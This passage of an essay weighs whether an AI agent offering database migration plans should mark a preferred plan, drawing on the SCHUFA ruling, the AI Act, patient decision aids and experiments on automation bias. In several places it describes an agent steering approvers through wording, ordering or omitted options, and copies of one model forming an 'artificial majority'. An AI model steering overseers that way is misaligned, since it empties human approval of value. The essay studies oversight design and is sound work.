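The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this article to credit scores in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency for details of her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

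The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, since the lender usually can't explain how the agency calculated the score.

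Under this test, neither the number of options nor a bank employee's formal power to say yes matters. But the Court set no threshold for "strongly", and a bank's rate of agreement with the scores would be as ambiguous as a manager's approval log.

The judgment also does not depend on whether following the score is sensible. The unbiased manager draws strongly on the tag because she always follows it. By the Court's reasoning, the agent has then made the choice, even though she was right to follow a tag that is more reliable than she is. Article 22 itself would not cover her migration, because choosing a database plan is not a decision about a particular person. It could cover an agent that presents three job applicants and marks one as recommended.

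### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions.

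These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. An ordinary database migration would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 14 does not forbid a recommended label, so a provider could keep the label, warn users about automation bias and give them a button for rejecting the output. Making users aware of the bias may not protect them much, though, as the fund experiment suggested. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions for law enforcement and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

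### Balance in patient decision aids

Medicine has a stricter standard for patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that explain the options for a particular decision, such as surgery or active surveillance for prostate cancer. An international group of researchers, clinicians and patients wrote the International Patient Decision Aid Standards for judging them. An aid must describe the options and show their good and bad features in equal detail. It should not recommend one option over another.

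The standards apply only to the aid, so the doctor may still recommend a treatment during the consultation. They are meant for decisions in which the best option depends on what the patient values. If one treatment is plainly better, an evenly balanced aid could mislead patients into thinking the choice is close. As with the FDA's exception, someone must therefore first judge whether there is a real choice to make.

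### What a menu with one recommended plan would pass

Each of these rules implies a test for an AI agent's list of three database migration plans, though none was written for such an agent.

| Test | What it examines | Three plans, one marked "(Recommended)" |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, third criterion | Whether the software gives one specific output or several options | Passes, as a prioritised list does |
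| FDA, fourth criterion | Whether the reader has the information and time to check the advice | Passes with full evidence; fails with one sentence per plan or a short countdown |
| SCHUFA judgment | How strongly the decision draws on the output | Depends on how approvers use the mark |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether people can recognise over-reliance and override the output | Can pass with the mark in place |
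| Patient decision aids | Whether the presentation is balanced and gives no advice | Fails |

The number of options is the easiest feature to check but also the easiest to fake, because an agent can always add a weak plan. The weight people give the output comes closest to showing whether a person has made a choice, but a regulator can only measure it once people are using the system.

An inspector can judge whether a menu is balanced by looking at the screen, before anyone uses it. A menu without the word "recommended" would still fail if the agent described its preferred option more fully than the others.

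## Should an AI that writes plans mark the one it prefers?

An agent can steer a manager without the word "recommended", through the order and wording of its plans and the options it leaves out. The best argument for marking the preferred plan starts from the risk that removing the label would leave the agent's influence in place and take away the only visible sign of it.

### The case for marking

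The tag on the replication plan gives the manager information, and hiding it could make her choice worse. The earlier calculations and the fund experiment suggested that even an imperfect adviser can help people who judge less well alone. The tag also frees her attention for examining the plan that is most likely to go ahead.

Interface designers often favor marking a preferred option. Apple's *Multiple options*, a page of advice for developers whose apps use machine learning, recommends listing the most likely option first and, where it makes sense, selecting it by default so that people can reach their goal "without reading through every option". It also advises them to keep lists short, offer options that really differ and point out the differences.

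Its examples are driving routes, music suggestions and automatic photo crops. Someone who dislikes a crop can undo it in a second, so ignoring the alternatives does little harm. A manager who ignores them when choosing a migration plan hasn't done the check her company wanted from her.

Apple also suggests using people's selections to improve later suggestions, but this becomes unreliable once the app preselects an option, because some people keep whatever is preselected. An app that treats their selections as preferences will rank the same option first with more confidence next time.

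The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar loop for AI agents, in which tired overseers approve quickly, developers count the approvals as successes, and training then favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The paper presents this as a risk and does not measure it.

The last argument for marking is that it makes the AI's preference easier to audit. A company can count how often marked plans turn out well and test how much the mark influences approvers. Both are much harder when the preference shows only in the wording or in which options the AI leaves out.

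But a tag adds to these other influences instead of replacing them. The argument supports recording the agent's preference, which the company could do in a log that the manager sees only after she has chosen a plan.

### The case against marking

Human approval protects a company only when the agent tags the wrong plan. When the tag is right, a careful manager and one who presses Enter without reading produce the same result. In the fund experiment, wrong advice hurt skilled investors far more than correct advice helped them. On this argument, an agent that both writes the plans and tags one makes the approver less likely to catch its mistakes, which is why the open agency model gives evaluation to separate systems.

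Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, criticises the common practice of having an AI system recommend something and then defend it, because the defence explains how the machine reached its answer but does little to help people reach their own. He wants "pre-conclusive" tools, which support people's reasoning but leave the conclusion to them. He adds that people may regret a bad outcome more if they can't justify the decision, so professionals may avoid opaque tools in risky work. Koon bases these design principles on earlier research and ran no experiment of his own.

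However, removing the tag does not make the manager's judgement independent, because she still reads the agent's descriptions of plans the agent selected. Sepsis physicians who saw an unmarked list of treatments were no more critical of poor suggestions than those who saw one recommendation. Even an independent choice would only be a guess if the manager couldn't tell a sound plan from an unsound one.

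She would be better off with help in judging the plans. One proposal tries to give that help while withholding the verdict.

### Evidence without a verdict

Miller (2023) calls this approach *evaluative AI* in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support*. He asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering, offers evidence for and against it, and never gives an answer. When a speaker asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. The poll was about imaginary friends, so it is weak evidence of which kind of software people would use.

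An evaluative system may first rule out unlikely options. The person then chooses which remaining options to examine, and the system shows the evidence for and against each one, however it rates that option. In Miller's example, a skin lesion has seven possible diagnoses, and the system highlights three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the system lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against it. For the weekend migration plan, the supporting evidence might be that nobody can change a record while the agent copies it, and the opposing evidence might be that an overrun would leave staff without a system on Monday morning.

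Miller takes the idea from research on how experts decide. He cites a study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who stuck to an early diagnosis did poorly and those who kept every possibility open did not do much better. The best performers settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it. This slightly weakens the case against marking a preferred plan, since an early favourite did no harm to trainees who went on to test it.

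Miller intends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore. He acknowledges that it probably takes more mental effort than a recommendation, that people may like it less, and that they may ignore the evidence, as they have often ignored explanations. It also does not help anyone work out how much each outcome matters to the people affected.

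Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran an early test with 302 people recruited online. Each participant judged whether 12 houses belonged in the low, medium or high price category, using six features such as age and location. For each feature, the system calculated a *weight of evidence*:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | category) ÷ P(feature | any other category)]

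Suppose 60% of high-priced houses and 20% of other houses have top-grade construction. Seeing top-grade construction then triples the odds that a house is high-priced, so the weight is positive. If top-grade construction were rarer among high-priced houses than among the others, the weight would be negative.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with the model when it was right | Average total time |
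|---|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction and the evidence on it | 74% | 18% | 17.9 minutes |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 54% | 41% | 18.6 minutes |
| Evidence for and against all three categories, with no prediction | 53% | 24% | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw the evidence on every category did much better than people who saw a prediction when that prediction was wrong, and only slightly worse when it was correct. They took no longer, and they had the best scores on a measure that combines accuracy with confidence. Showing only the evidence on the predicted category, without the prediction itself, worked badly, apparently because participants couldn't tell which category the evidence was about.

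The gain from removing the verdict depends on how often the model is wrong, and the researchers had chosen houses so that it was wrong on half of them. Removing the verdict cut agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points and with right ones by about 7. If everyone who stopped following a wrong prediction chose the correct category instead, removing the verdict would improve accuracy only if the model were right less than about 76% of the time. Some participants probably switched to the other wrong category, which would lower that threshold.

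Evidence alone can also act as a recommendation. The categories were equally common in the data behind this model, so its pick is the category with the highest total weight, and anyone can find it by adding up the weights. For one house, all the evidence favoured the medium category, and every participant chose medium although the house was in the high one. An agent's lists of pros and cons could mislead a manager in the same way if the agent has misjudged the database.

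Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, got a less encouraging result. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 personal characteristics. They could earn up to £6 for accurate estimates. The error score below is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

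| Help from the AI | Error score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The last row shows the version modelled on Miller's proposal. It had the worst average score, although the differences in score between the groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). It also took about ten seconds longer per estimate than a bare recommendation. Only 57 of its 91 participants opened both sides of the evidence every time. When people described how they decided, those without AI help mentioned about three of the characteristics on average, and those with any kind of help mentioned two or fewer. Evidence may therefore replace some of a person's own thinking, much as a recommendation does.

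The two results conflict less than they appear to. Kornowicz's model was right in 15 of the 20 cases he used, close to the threshold calculated from the house experiment, so removing its verdict could help little. Both experiments used laypeople and short tasks, while Miller's proposal is for people who know their field and are responsible for the result. If the migration agent is right 70% of the time, these experiments give no clear reason to expect that hiding its verdict would help or harm.

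### Requiring a choice

Several designs fall between preselecting the agent's favourite plan and giving no recommendation. They keep the agent's opinion but change when or how the manager gets it. The mildest is active choice, in which she must pick a plan before anything happens, so neither silence nor a reflexive press of Enter approves a preset plan.

There is good evidence that leaving options unmarked reduces the influence of defaults, though it comes from other settings. Doctors prescribed the preset number of opioid tablets less often once the field was left blank, and people agreed to donate organs far more often when they had to choose than when the default was not to donate.

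Active choice takes the manager a little time on every decision, even when she has no opinion. If she has to pick, she may just take the top plan. A button that says "you choose" would let her delegate openly, and the log would record a delegation instead of a comparison she never made. Active choice also doesn't change the label or the order of the list.

### Showing the mark after a first pick

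A stronger design hides the tag until the manager has made her own choice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with related designs. They call these designs *cognitive forcing functions* because they make people think before they can use an AI's answer. According to Le and colleagues, one of the other versions showed the recommendation only on request, and another showed it after a 30-second wait.

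These forcing designs significantly reduced acceptance of wrong recommendations compared with explanations alone. Miller describes the reduction as slight and notes that overall performance did not differ significantly. Participants liked the forcing designs least. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking most, so a manager who habitually clicks through dialogs might benefit less than a colleague who was already careful.

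Making a choice before seeing an AI's advice only partly protects people from following bad advice. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people in Japan make 50 yes-or-no predictions each, answering each one before seeing any AI advice. Some predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, others whether a defendant would reoffend, and others whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. When people's first answer was right and a single AI adviser gave the wrong one, they switched to the wrong answer in 51% of cases on income, 27% on reoffending and 44% on dating.

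People who commit to an answer early are also slower to accept good advice. Trauma staff who had already answered mostly kept their wrong answers when the AI contradicted them. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged an image first made less use of AI advice that was more accurate than they were. They also cite earlier findings that forcing designs take more time and lower trust. Committing first therefore suits a manager whose own judgement is good. If she knows little about databases, she is likely to make a poor first choice and then resist the AI's better advice.

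Mitchell and colleagues recommend a first pick for another reason, that it leaves a record for later analysis. That record would be reliable only if the software shuffled the plans, because an agent that lists its preferred plan first reveals its preference before the tag appears.

### Marks from several advisers

The tag could also come from systems that did not write the plans. In theory, several systems should do much better than one. If each is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time and a majority vote of five 84%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many systems vote.

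Tsuchiya and Baba gave participants one, three or five AI advisers. Each was a simple prediction model that was right in exactly 70% of the test cases, with an explanation written by a language model. With three advisers instead of one, participants' accuracy rose from about 71% to 74% on income and from 64% to 68% on dating, with no significant change on reoffending. Five advisers did not improve accuracy further. The benefit was smaller than independent advisers could offer, probably because the models had learned from the same data and because people did not simply follow the majority.

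Agreement among the advisers influenced people strongly. When three advisers unanimously gave a wrong answer on income, people who had started with the right answer kept it in 21% of cases. When the advisers were split and the majority was wrong, people kept the right answer in 60%. With one dissenter among five advisers, the share of people who switched to the majority fell from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating. But a three-to-two split did not improve accuracy, and it lowered people's confidence on two of the three tasks. Agreement depended on the case and was not randomised, so some of these differences may arise because advisers agree more often on clear cases.

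Participants had to read each adviser's explanation in turn, and those with three advisers on the income task felt less in charge of their decisions than those with one or five. For the migration, the larger risk is that three copies of one model all recommend the replication plan because they share a mistake, and the manager sees a unanimous panel. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could create such an "artificial majority" on purpose, since copying an AI adviser is far easier than recruiting another person. A company that wants a second opinion should use a different model and prominently display that model's strongest objection to the tagged plan, even when it recommends the same plan overall.

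### A mark that gives its margin and reason

A bare "recommended" tag looks the same whether the agent strongly prefers the replication plan or has almost no preference. A fuller one might read: "Recommended by a narrow margin, because it interrupts the service for minutes instead of a night. If a night's shutdown is acceptable, the weekend plan is cheaper and simpler." The manager can use the margin to judge when her own check is most worthwhile. Because the tag also gives a reason, she can accept the agent's facts but reject the priority it puts on a short interruption.

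As the earlier calculation showed, a manager does better if she can tell the agent's reliable cases from its unreliable ones. A stated margin helps her do this only if the plans the agent calls clear winners succeed more often than those it calls narrow winners. The company can check this over many similar recommendations, but not from a single migration.

In the closest experiment Kornowicz describes, Ma and colleagues (2023) showed a recommendation only when the AI was more likely than the person to be right about the case. People thought more independently and followed wrong advice less often. An agent could likewise tag a plan only when that plan is well ahead of the others. The manager would soon learn to read a missing tag as a close call.

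Reasons can persuade people to follow a recommendation even when it is wrong. In the house experiment, people who saw a prediction with its evidence followed it 74% of the time when it was wrong. In Kornowicz's study, adding evidence to a recommendation made participants take 16 seconds longer per estimate and did not improve their estimates. Including the strongest point against the marked plan would help the manager look for evidence against it, as Rudolph's best trainees did with their own favourites.

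### No countdown before an irreversible step

In the remaining design, an agent could run a countdown before steps that it can undo, such as copying records to the new database, but wait as long as necessary for the manager's reply before deleting the old one. It would then never take a permanent step just because the manager hadn't replied. Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar called action gating, in which the agent needs explicit verification before a consequential step and may offer alternatives instead of one plan to accept or reject.

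Experiments on defaults indirectly support giving people time to decide, since presets influenced them less when they had more time or had to wait. Giving them that time delays the work, which is why Anthropic introduced a sixty-second timer for questions, a change it later reversed. An agent can reduce the delay by doing reversible work while it waits and by asking about several related steps at once.

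Reversible work can still bias the decision. Once the agent has kept the two databases in sync for two weeks, the replication plan is the status quo, and the manager may be reluctant to stop it even if a better plan appears. She should therefore pick the plan before the copying starts, and the agent should ask her again before the switch.

### Matching the design to the decision

The earlier experiments suggested that marking a preferred plan helps most when the plans differ in quality in ways the approver can't easily see, and least when the choice depends on values. If a manager is choosing between a night's interruption and two months of disruption, the agent can ask which matters more to them, or say which plan suits each priority, without recommending one overall.

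High stakes justify the slower designs, but which one to use depends on what the approver can judge. A manager who understands databases gains from choosing before she sees the tag, while one who doesn't needs the tag and something she can check herself, such as the result of a test run on a copy of the database. If she can't judge that either, the company should find an approver who can, because her approval won't be a safeguard however the options are labeled.

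The matches below are inferences from experiments that mostly used laypeople, short tasks and small stakes.

| Decision | Stakes | Reversible? | Can the approver judge? | Options differ mainly in | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping a photo | Low | Yes | Easily | Taste | List the likeliest option first and preselect it; a countdown does little harm |
| Choosing a software library for a prototype | Low | Yes | Hardly | Quality | Mark one with a short reason, and offer a "you choose" button |
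| Setting the hour of the database switch | Medium | Partly | Yes, because she knows the company's calendar | Values | Active choice with no mark; the agent lists what each hour would disrupt |
| Choosing a migration plan, with a manager who knows databases | High | Not after the old database is gone | Yes | Quality | Shuffled plans with evidence for and against each; the mark appears after her first pick; no countdown on irreversible steps |
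| Choosing a migration plan, with a manager who doesn't | High | Not after the old database is gone | Hardly | Quality | A mark with its margin, reason and main objection; a different model's review; a rehearsal she can check; no countdown on irreversible steps |
| Choosing between surgery and monitoring for a slow-growing cancer | High | Surgery is not | The patient knows what matters to them, but not the medical facts | Values | No mark; equal detail on every option; no countdown |
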